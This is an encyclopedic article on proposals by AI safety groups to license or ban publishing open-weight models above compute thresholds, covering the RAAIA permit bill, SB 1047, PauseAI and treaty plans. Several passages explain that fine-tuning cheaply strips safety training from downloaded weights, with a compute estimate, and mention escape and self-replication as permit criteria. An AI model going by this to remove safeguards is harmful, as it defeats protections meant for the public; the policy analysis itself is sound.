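# AI safety groups' proposals to restrict open-weight models above compute thresholds

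## Open weights, compute thresholds and the first proposals of 2023

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whatever the licence. From 2023 on, several AI safety groups, most of them small non-profits worried about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, proposed that publishing such models above a set amount of training computation should require government approval or be illegal. Some of the proposals explicitly forbid publication, while others hardly mention it but give developers duties that are impossible to carry out once strangers have downloaded the model. People who build on open models objected loudly, and the question is still unsettled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper in favour of tiered release after a risk assessment, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

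### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Analysts at the California State Assembly describe training as an optimisation problem in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, until the model's predictions differ as little as possible from the actual outcomes. A language model predicts the next fragment of text, or token. The trained weights are a long list of numbers. Llama 2 70B, which Meta published in July 2023, has about 70 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

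A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, fix flaws or switch the model off. After publishing the weights, it can do none of this, because the copies run on other people's hardware with no link back to the company, which does not know how many exist. The copies remain even if a licence forbids certain uses and a court punishes someone for breaking it.

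Anyone with a model's weights can also undo its safety training by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, at a small fraction of the original cost, to change its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives the example of a model trained not to hack, which anybody can download and retrain to hack.

The same freedom to inspect and alter a model makes open weights valuable to researchers and small firms. CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* records a 2024 event at the Washington think tank, where one speaker listed competition, innovation, research capacity and perhaps security among the benefits. The speaker also named two risks: misuse becomes harder to control, and the people responsible for it become harder to hold to account.

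### Why regulators count computation

A regulator would prefer to restrict dangerous capabilities directly. The trouble, as Larsen (2023) argued in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards is imperfect too. People sometimes find a way to get more out of a model after its release; his example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model reason step by step. (Thomas Larsen was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, one of the groups discussed below.)

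Computation is easier to know in advance because a developer has to pay for it. It is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions, rather than the number per second. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, called the FLOP number "sort of the best thing we have".

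For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N is the number in use.

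OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. This puts its training compute at 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta reported training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi reported 3.5 trillion tokens for Falcon 180B, an open-weight model it released in September 2023, which comes to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

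The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wants a threshold to be clear, measurable and verifiable, but expects every threshold to become obsolete. Algorithms get more efficient, and developers can also use distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, or let a model do more computation when it answers. Larsen estimated that more efficient algorithms cut the computation needed to build a dangerous system by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. If so, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about seven and a half years. A threshold meant to track a constant level of danger therefore has to come down, and each reduction extends the rules to developers with smaller budgets.

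Google (2023), lobbying on the European Union's AI Act that autumn, objected to using compute as the test at all. If the law needed an extra tier for powerful models, the company wanted it defined by evaluations of what the models can do. Capabilities are closer than compute to what people care about, but evaluating them is not much help to a regulator who has to decide before the training run starts.

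### Three proposals from 2023

In April 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public 34 questions about how to hold AI developers accountable, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). In response, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit best known for a one-sentence public statement on AI risk, proposed a category of "powerful AI systems". A model would qualify by meeting any one of several thresholds, such as 10^23 FLOP of training compute, 80 billion parameters, or a score above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The compute threshold was meant to roughly match what GPT-3 had needed, and the group wanted it updated as algorithms improved.

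The Center for AI Safety supported licensing rather than an outright ban on publication. Its AI Safety Newsletter (2023) of 27 June outlined possible licence requirements. Before training, a company might have to secure its systems against theft of the model and commit to deploying it gradually. After training, it might have to demonstrate that the model is safe, as a drug maker does. It is hard to see how open weights could meet all these requirements. Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of protecting them from theft, and would make the model available to everyone at once rather than gradually. Still, a lenient regulator could have accepted a safety case for a weak open model, so how much the scheme would have restricted in practice depended on who ran it.

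The Future Society, a think tank that advises on AI policy in Europe and the United States, proposed rules for the EU's AI Act in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). The paper sorts the field into generative AI systems, "Type-I" general-purpose models and cutting-edge "Type-II" models, with more duties at each higher tier. It uses compute as a stand-in for generality "until better metrics are available". According to 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer and critic of such rules, Type II starts at 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU and runs up to 10^26 FLOP or 88%. The group's own summary treats Type II as the top tier, so it is unclear what the ceiling was for. 1a3orn also reports that a Type II provider would have to monitor its model continuously and be able to roll it back or shut it down after deployment.

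Developers of open-weight models could not meet that last duty, however lenient the regulator was about safety cases, because they cannot retract files from other people's computers. The duty would therefore effectively ban publishing weights, although 1a3orn describes no explicit ban in the proposal. According to 1a3orn, the think tank also objected to a standard clause in the Apache licence, which many open-source projects use, because the clause disclaims any guarantee that the software is fit for its purpose.

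The Center for AI Policy (2023), a Washington lobbying group with no connection to the Center for AI Safety, launched with a proposal for a federal authority that would monitor hardware and license the development of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model would count as "frontier" if it scored 70% on MMLU or was trained on a trillion tokens, and the proposal also set thresholds for size and cost. In an October memo to a federal advisory committee, Larsen (2023) asked that companies be required to get a licence before they could "develop or deploy" a new frontier model. Six days later, the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) added that the licensing body should consider which model components a developer intends to share, and with whom. At this stage, licences would also cover publication,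 and the regulator could approve it.

1a3orn cites a later interview in which the group put models above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or above 85% on MMLU, in a "high risk" category whose weights nobody could publish. This is the only position described here that explicitly bans release.

| Model | Training compute | Center for AI Safety (10^23 FLOP) | The Future Society, Type II (from 10^23 FLOP) | Center for AI Policy, later figure (3 × 10^24 FLOP) |
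|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (never published) | about 3 × 10^23 | above | above | below |
| Llama 2 70B | about 8 × 10^23 | above | above | below |
| Falcon 180B | about 4 × 10^24 | above | above | above |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the Center for AI Safety's example. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills since then have often used a similarly high threshold.

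### Would the rules have outlawed models already in use?

In January 2024, 1a3orn wrote that many groups and individuals had backed rules that would have made it a crime to publish models then in circulation, and that even more had backed rules that would freeze open models at about their current level. 1a3orn was rebutting the common reassurance that safety groups only want to restrict a few future models and have never tried to ban the open models people already run. 1a3orn's list of these groups and individuals included PauseAI, a protest group that had accused Meta of recklessness for releasing Llama 2.

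The charge holds up on scope for two of the three groups. Llama 2 70B used about eight times as much training compute as the Center for AI Safety's example figure. The group did not choose the number with Llama 2 in mind, because the model was not yet out when it wrote to NTIA. But BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model published by an international research collaboration in 2022, was already over the 80-billion mark. Llama 2 also exceeds The Future Society's threshold on compute and, by less than one point, on MMLU, where it scores 68.9%. "Outlawed" fairly describes the effect a duty to retract would have had, but applying the word to the Center for AI Safety's licence requires an inference, though a reasonable one.

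The Center for AI Policy changed which open models its proposal would cover. Commenters on its launch post pointed out that the trillion-token threshold covered Llama 2 and nearly every other recent open language model. Larsen agreed, dropped that criterion and promised to exempt existing open models, since putting them "back in the box" was intractable. He explained that the 70% MMLU threshold was deliberately set just above Llama 2's score. Regulating weaker models would achieve little while everyone could use Llama 2 instead, but a stronger model might plausibly serve as the base for something dangerous. He thought that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe. The later threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP exempts Llama 2 but covers Falcon 180B, although 1a3orn acknowledged that an American law might have had little effect on a developer in the United Arab Emirates.

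The claim that these groups wanted to stop open models from getting better is true of the Center for AI Policy, but the claim that they wanted to take existing models away from users is not. Larsen said that open-sourcing models at the current frontier was dangerous and that he wanted to "prevent future extensions of the bar". His position fits poorly with the view in Astral Codex Ten that most safety organisations are neutral on open weights, and that the few with incompatible policies regard the loss of open models as collateral damage. That view may well describe The Future Society, but Larsen restricted open models on purpose in his proposals.

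One of the groups' two general replies to their critics was that the numbers were provisional. The Center for AI Safety gave its figures as examples, and Larsen called his a work in progress, likely to change a lot. They did change. The Center for AI Policy's permit bill of April 2024, the RAAIA, started its middle tier at 10^24 FLOP, in the text that Zvi quotes in *RTFB*, and its 2025 bill exempted any developer spending less than $1 billion on training. But a provisional threshold can also move down, and both centers wanted theirs to fall as algorithms improved. If the 3 × 10^24 line had fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year, Larsen's own rate, it would have reached the amount of compute used to train Llama 2 in under a year and a half.

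The other reply was that the rules would affect very few developers. The Future Society counted about ten providers of Type II models, and the Center for AI Safety expected to regulate only "a small fraction" of AI development. These estimates are plausible for companies that train large models from scratch, but the critics were also counting people who fine-tune existing models. When the Center for AI Policy launched, a search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results, and dozens of fine-tuned versions had already passed 70% on MMLU. A benchmark threshold can therefore cover a hobbyist who spent almost nothing on computation. In response, Larsen edited the launch post to say that the rules would affect a few large labs "and people working with their models". One critic answered that the added phrase covered many thousands of people.

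Larsen's remedy for over-inclusion was a fast track for the regulator to clear models that pose no catastrophic risk. His examples were recommender systems, self-driving software, weather prediction and image recognition. None of these is a general-purpose language model, which is what the people complaining were working on. They would have had to trust the regulator's judgement, and much of the dispute is about that trust. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Larsen's essay, suspected that people who disagreed about the policy really disagreed about how good the regulator would be. If it clears harmless models quickly, a broad definition does little harm. Critics in the launch thread expected the agency to receive thousands of applications and either become a nuisance to everyone or approve them all without proper review.

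Other critics thought release was the wrong thing to regulate. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that if AI becomes extremely powerful, restrictions would limit access to people rich enough to train their own models or willing to steal them. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) more practically suggested legislating only on deployment, meaning the running of a model in a product or service. Large companies mostly deploy their models without releasing them, so a law on release barely affects them and falls on open developers instead. Regulating deployment works well when the deployer is an identifiable company. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it in private is also deploying it, and a regulator who cannot detect that person can act only when the model is published.

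## The Center for AI Policy's permit bill of 2024

President Biden's executive order required the NTIA to study powerful models with widely available weights, and in February 2024 the agency asked for public comments. It received more than 300, according to NTIA (2024). The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), dated 29 March, made two main recommendations: the government should get better at forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive, and it should prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

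By then the group had already drafted a law that could do this, the RAAIA. It posted the bill on 11 March and announced it to the press on 9 April. A note in the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) links the bill to an action plan by the firm Gladstone AI. The RAAIA is model legislation, a finished text that any member of Congress could introduce, though none had by that summer. It would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours this kind of regulation, went through the text section by section.

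### The tiers

A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP starts out as "low-concern", and its developer has no duties. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP or more is "medium-concern", the label for systems with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks, such as substantially speeding up the development of bioweapons. Its developer must register the training plan in advance (who is training the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute) and then test the model every month.

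A system is "high-concern" under the bill if it has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if it is at or very near the frontier, because nobody fully understands the threats there yet. Compute alone does not put a model in this category. In practice, a medium-concern model becomes high-concern when it reaches 80% on any one of several listed benchmarks. The developer must then stop training and report it, and needs permits from then on.

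The bill also creates a still higher tier for "extremely high-concern" systems. The agency would have a year to define the tier and 30 months to write its deployment rules. The agency would have to consider, for example, whether there is a mathematical proof that a system is robustly aligned (that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi expected the answers to be no for any system in the tier, which would mean that nobody could deploy one any time soon.

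### Four permits

The developer of a high-concern model needs four separate permits, each with its own scoring criteria.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features named in the application | Expected capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting them, plans to halt if the predictions fail, compute budget, protection against the model escaping |
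| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, limiting access to permit holders, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final version, for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment, traceability, keeping the model out of places without adequate AI law, preventing risky modifications, ability to monitor and shut down, danger of the AI advancing AI or replicating itself, danger of catastrophic misuse |

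Applicants would also get scores for criteria such as their insurance, their plans for reporting incidents and their reputation. The agency would decide how much each criterion counts and what score is good enough. A panel of three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would review each application, normally within 60 days. Rejected applicants could go to an appeals board and then to the courts.

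The fast track that Larsen had proposed for specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting, consists of a form of less than two pages. A grandfather clause exempts systems that already exist when the law passes. Open-source projects do not pay application fees.

### An open model goes through the process

Suppose an American start-up plans to train a new language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publish the weights. This is somewhat more compute than Falcon 180B used. Fenwick points out in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that no publicly known model had exceeded ten times this amount, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, by April 2024.

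If the model never reaches 80% on a listed benchmark, the start-up only has to register its plan, run the monthly tests and submit the results. Only high-concern models need permits for their weights and deployment, so the start-up can publish the weights whenever it likes.

The bill's effect after the upload is less clear. Strangers will fine-tune the model, and somebody may push a copy past 80%, much as hobbyists pushed versions of Llama 2 past the group's 2023 MMLU threshold. That hobbyist might be committing a crime, because using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year in jail. But the low-concern tier covers any system that used less than 10^24 FLOP "during its final training run", and the hobbyist could argue that the final run was the fine-tuning, which took almost no compute. A later House bill avoids this ambiguity because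 its 10^26 threshold counts the original training run together with any substantial modification afterwards, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

If a monthly test during training instead comes back at 82%, the start-up has to stop and report the score. It needs a permit for its chips, one to resume training, one to keep the weights and one to release them. For the hardware and training permits, it is in much the same position as a company that plans to keep its model private, since both can guard their chips and write down what they expect the model to do. Its plan to release the model openly makes the weights and deployment permits harder to get.

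Section 8(k) calls for "fairly considering both the risks and benefits" of open-source frontier systems. The risks include the chance that such a system would be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later turned out to be dangerous, and the benefits are those of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. The agency must go through all the criteria and may not refuse a model automatically because it is open.

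### Do the criteria amount to a ban?

Zvi did not think section 8(k) could get an open model a permit. By his count, an open model fails five of the eight considerations in the deployment criteria. Its developer cannot trace who is using it, keep it out of countries without adequate AI laws, prevent modifications that make it riskier, or monitor it and shut it down. Evidence of alignment does not help much either, because anyone can fine-tune the alignment away. He concluded that if the agency takes the criteria seriously, a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period". He considers this the right result and wrote that open-weight advocates had never shown him another way to achieve the bill's purpose.

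His count is correct, and the weights permit puts the start-up at a further disadvantage. Three of that permit's four criteria concern knowing the customers, preventing theft and limiting access to permit holders, and a company that gives its weights to everyone does none of these. An open model therefore fails eight of the twelve considerations for the two permits. The other four concern how dangerous the model is. A company that sells access through its own servers can raise its score by paying for better monitoring, but an open developer has to rely on the agency finding the model fairly harmless.

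That could happen, though, and Zvi's argument goes too far here. He assumes that a high-concern model is dangerous, in which case no reasonable criteria would allow the release of its weights. But the start-up's model became high-concern because it scored 82% on a benchmark, and a model can score well without being much use to someone building a bioweapon. A panel that looked for dangerous capabilities, found none and took section 8(k) seriously could approve the release. The bill sets no pass mark, so eight failures wouldn't automatically rule it out. Even then, everyone who downloads the model might also need a weights permit, because the permit covers possession.

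So the permit system in practice bans models that the agency believes to be dangerous. Developers of harmless models that cross a benchmark threshold can't be sure of getting a permit, and investors may see that risk as little different from a ban. Zvi himself worried that developers would pay for an expensive system and only then find out whether they may deploy it.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, described the effect on open source more harshly in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure that each has a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Jason Green-Lowe, who was the Center for AI Policy's executive director, called this false in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024), citing the fee exemption and the requirement that regulators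 apply the rules fairly so as not to disadvantage open approaches. Chilson does seem to have treated a scoring criterion as an absolute duty. But a fee exemption doesn't help a developer who loses points for not knowing who the users are, and open models would still score low under fairly applied criteria that they mostly cannot meet.

Green-Lowe also wrote that the bill "explicitly exempts" weather forecasting models, which Chilson had listed among the systems it would govern. In Zvi's reading, these models would still require an application, though the two-page form is a small burden.

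### Liability, chips and emergencies

A permit would not protect the start-up from lawsuits. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness, although there are exceptions for good-faith errors. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one responsible party. The bill explicitly rules out open source as a defence. If a stranger removed the model's safety training and caused a disaster, the start-up might well be the only party with money to pay.

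The bill would also require the government to track high-performance AI chips. Reason reports that anyone who buys, sells, gives away or transports even one of these chips without the required form would commit a crime. Tracking indirectly supports the limits on release by making it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret and train a model without a permit. It does little about models that are already public, because running or fine-tuning a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

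In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, restrict access to hardware, seize weights or stop frontier AI work altogether, for up to a year without congressional approval. Seizing the weights could end the danger from a private model, but not from one that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious official would presumably refuse open releases more often.

Chilson called these powers "dictatorial". He objected especially that the agency's head could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without the President's approval. Green-Lowe replied that such orders would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. The official could still act before getting approval. Zvi dislikes states of emergency too, but asked what else critics would want a President to do about an imminent threat from an AI system. He did not think waiting for Congress to pass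 a law was a serious answer.

### Other objections

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. Zvi mostly replied that Cato says such things about every bill, which may be true but does not settle whether this one is constitutional. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* sets out the legal dispute. Some commenters argued that model weights communicate information to a computer, as software code does, and that courts have recognised code as protected speech. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The RAAIA's drafters evidently expected constitutional challenges, because they asked courts to rewrite any unconstitutional provision so that it still reduces security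 risks as far as the Constitution allows.

The agency's discretion bothered supporters as well as opponents. Scoring applicants on reputation could let officials favour insiders or punish people they dislike, and Zvi gave the example of denying Elon Musk a permit. New rules could take effect at once if the agency declared that a delay would be risky. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could change one threshold by 20% and issue it again as a different rule. Zvi wanted that last provision removed. He still defended broad discretion in general, arguing that developers would find ways around fixed technical rules and that Congress is too slow to keep updating them. Open models would fail under strict rules, so their best hope is a sympathetic official, though a less sympathetic one may take over later.

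Zvi also thought the 10^24 FLOP threshold was too low. It is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the one in Biden's executive order. The low number matters less because crossing it would only have triggered registration and monthly tests. With a higher threshold, models below it would have had no monthly tests, so nobody would have noticed when one passed 80%.

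One reader of Zvi's analysis complained that the bill seems to treat America as the only country that can build advanced AI. This is a serious gap for open weights, because a permit system can stop a California company from publishing a model, but Americans could still download a similar one from abroad.

### The NTIA report and SB 1047

In July 2024 the NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence about marginal risk to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. Marginal risk is the danger that open weights add to what people could already do without them. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included licensing before release and a complete ban on distribution. In effect, the NTIA accepted the Center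 for AI Policy's request for better forecasting and put off its request to keep weights private.

The NTIA recognized that waiting for evidence is risky when nobody can take a model back. It chose to watch closed models, because what they can do today is a fair guide to what open models will do later. It called the time in between the "policymaking runway". The NTIA noted that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, so the plan depends on the runway being longer than the time the government needs to notice a danger and respond. The agency also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks. It argued that a ban in 2024 would have made evidence harder to collect, since researchers learn about these models by having the weights.

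Meanwhile, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the Center for AI Safety sponsored. It set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and did not require a permit to publish weights. Developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Unlike the shutdown requirement The Future Society proposed in 2023, this one excluded copies outside the developer's control, so a company could have published its weights without violating the requirement.

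A writer in The Dispatch called the bill an extensive compliance regime of doubtful constitutionality. In Reason, Chilson wrote that developers would have to prove in advance that a model could never cause critical damage. He also complained that variations of the word "reasonable" appear over 30 times in the text, which suggests that the bill required less than proof. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The bill Wiener introduced the following February was largely about protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

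### The 2025 bill and the end of the group

The Center for AI Policy's position on open weights also became milder. In *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance*, a report the group published in February, Wilson and Hine (2025) opposed blanket export controls on open models. Such controls would require checking every user's identity, which they expected to disrupt the development of specialised applications while doing little to stop misuse by China and nothing about misuse at home. They preferred that developers assess each model's risks before opening it and that independent auditors check the assessment. A developer might then publish most models freely but ask for a university email address before sharing the full components of a chemistry or biology model. This approach is much less restrictive than a general rule that high-risk weights stay private, although an honest assessment of a dangerous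 model could still lead the developer to keep it closed.

The group's revised bill of April 2025, the Responsible AI Act, would also rely on private auditors to certify that frontier systems have adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A smaller federal office would review each audit and either grant a deployment permit or demand more. In a 2025 funding appeal, Green-Lowe called the new version more "Republican-friendly". Its hardware rules are also looser, requiring reports only from wholesalers who sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter.

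For open models, the biggest change is probably the exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. An Nvidia H100 chip does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the start-up's run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.5 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $10 million, or 1% of the exemption limit. At the same prices, $1 billion buys about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the threshold at which the 2024 bill's duties began. The Center for AI Policy's announcement does not mention open weights. A developer above the exemption limit who wanted to publish a model's weights would need to convince an auditor that its safeguards are adequate, even though people who download the weights can remove them.

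The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still described the bill as close to "the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence would be more effective if anyone could enact it. But when his staff raised a ban or a pause in congressional offices, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, whereas raising mandatory audits got them invited back. He still wanted the government to start tracking chips and data centres so that it could impose a pause later if it decided to. By then the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and Green-Lowe warned that it would close within 30 days unless it found new donors. It did not find enough and closed in 2025.

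## Pause and treaty plans that join chip controls to limits on release

Green-Lowe wanted to keep a later pause possible, but other groups asked for one outright, usually through a treaty, so they had to explain how one country would know that another was complying. They too proposed tracking chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But tracking chips does not stop somebody from publishing a finished model, and the plans differ a lot in how they deal with that.

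### Why counting chips is not enough

One H100 chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate used in the earlier cost estimate for the 2025 bill, would take about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips would take about 29 days. Someone has to buy the chips, connect them and power them for a month, which gives a government several chances to detect the training run.

Adapting a model that is already public takes far less computation. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, probably more than enough to undo its safety training, takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, or about three hours of one H100's time. (The model is too big for one chip's memory, so in practice a person would rent several chips for less time.) This fine-tuning takes about 240,000 times less computation than the training run, and nobody could use a chip registry to distinguish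 it from ordinary use.

Limits on release also have a weakness without chip controls, since a developer could train a large model in secret and post it anonymously. The RAAIA covered both hardware and weights, with separate permits for each.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control the running of models as well as the training, which takes more invasive measures. Open-weight models are the hardest to control this way because, unlike closed models,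 they may be running in anybody's office instead of in a data centre that inspectors can visit.

### PauseAI's proposal and the protests at Meta

The protest group PauseAI (2024) wants all UN members to sign a treaty setting up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval for training runs above a certain size (PauseAI suggests a billion parameters) and for deployment. The proposal is dated 9 October 2024, and that version was still on the group's website in May 2026.

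PauseAI also proposes a much higher threshold, above which nobody could train a general-purpose model unless its safety "can be guaranteed". A model crosses this threshold if it has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or is expected to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. PauseAI thinks the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case the pause would never end. To catch violators, the group proposes tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and offering incentives to whistleblowers.

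Training Llama 2 and Falcon 180B took well under 10^25 FLOP each, but Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, which is above that threshold, less than three months before the date on the proposal. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The proposal never mentions open weights, but its deployment rule would still cover them: "Only allow deployment of models after no dangerous capabilities are present." If the agency counts publication as deployment, a developer needs approval before uploading the weights. If it doesn't, everyone who downloads the model and puts it into service needs approval. That is hardly practical, so an agency would presumably choose the first reading.

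A weak model could pass the tests, so this isn't necessarily a ban. But the testers would have to consider what strangers could turn the model into by fine-tuning it, which the text doesn't address. It is also unclear what would count as passing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the British government's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. PauseAI itself warns against relying fully on evaluations. An agency might therefore never approve a capable open model if it took the rule literally, but it would approve many if it accepted clean test results.

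For the longer term, PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms, in case a discovery lets people train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. It says governments could enforce this the way they enforce bans on illegal pornography. Such limits would restrict openness much more broadly than the approval of deployments, since they would apply to ideas as well as finished models. PauseAI would also consider limiting how powerful chips may become.

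The protest aimed most directly at open weights took place on 29 September 2023 outside Meta's building in San Francisco. According to PauseAI's list, it was not an official PauseAI event. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) announced that the demonstrators wanted Meta to stop publishing weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation". beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, gives the opposing view that only an open approach can make people trust AI.

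The organiser, Holly Elmore, had trouble with the message even among people worried about AI. In the comments on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation Sept 29*, her call for the demonstration, one reader pointed out that Meta also published base models, which have no safety training to remove. Elmore said she had not realised this and offered to change her wording. Another reader thought that giving models away looks virtuous to most people, so the protest would mainly make the companies with more advanced, closed models look good. Elmore answered that the public favoured slowing AI down and did not yet understand the risks of sharing weights. But she wrote that the issue "requires a lot of inferential distance crossing" and that she would probably keep her next several events focused on a pause.

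PauseAI has also made the broader demand at later protests. In February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta to demand that company heads publicly support a pause. The march still targeted Meta, but also two companies whose best models are closed.

### Three plans and what they say about open models

Three other plans are more detailed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) offers a short treaty text by Miotti and Akash Wasil. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls; one contributor, Joep Meindertsma, is from PauseAI. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is the longest and includes commentary on each article.

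| Plan | Models already public | New releases | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | silent | need approval if publication counts as deployment | possible later limits on algorithms |
| Miotti | illegal to possess or use above 10^24 FLOP | illegal above 10^24 FLOP | no restriction |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | out of reach of the proposed lock | need a key from an outside body | no restriction |
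| Scher and colleagues | legal to use, with a cap on further training | none above 10^24 FLOP; silent on smaller models | illegal to publish prohibited research |

Miotti's treaty would restrict open models the most, though it doesn't name them. Countries would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP. This would cover uploading weights, which is a transfer, and keeping a downloaded copy, which is possession. The article has no exemption for existing models, so anyone with a copy of Falcon 180B, released two months earlier, would have had to delete it.

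The treaty sets a second threshold at 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 could reach in about 29 days. Anybody who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security requirements or outside audits. Llama 2 70B is in this range, so the rule, taken literally, would apply to a student running it at home, and it is hard to imagine what information security would mean for a file that anyone can download. The treaty also calls for countries to rehearse stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but its example is withdrawing access to a company's servers, which would not stop the spread of published weights.

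The Pause Button report proposes the most direct technical way to control publication, which it calls "model locking". Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt and run them. A developer could train and test a model but would need a key from an outside body, perhaps a national regulator or a treaty organisation, before deploying it elsewhere or publishing it. The report estimates that the technology needs one to five years of work. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking would not stop a developer from misusing its own model internally. It also would not restrict weights that are already public, which are unencrypted.

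Other mechanisms in the report limit training. A chip might come with a budget of operations and stop working until its owner obtains a new licence, or hardware might restrict how many chips can work together. Neither would do much to prevent fine-tuning. One H100 can perform enough operations in a month for about 240 fine-tuning runs like the one described above, so a budget large enough for ordinary business would also be enough to strip the safety training from many open models.

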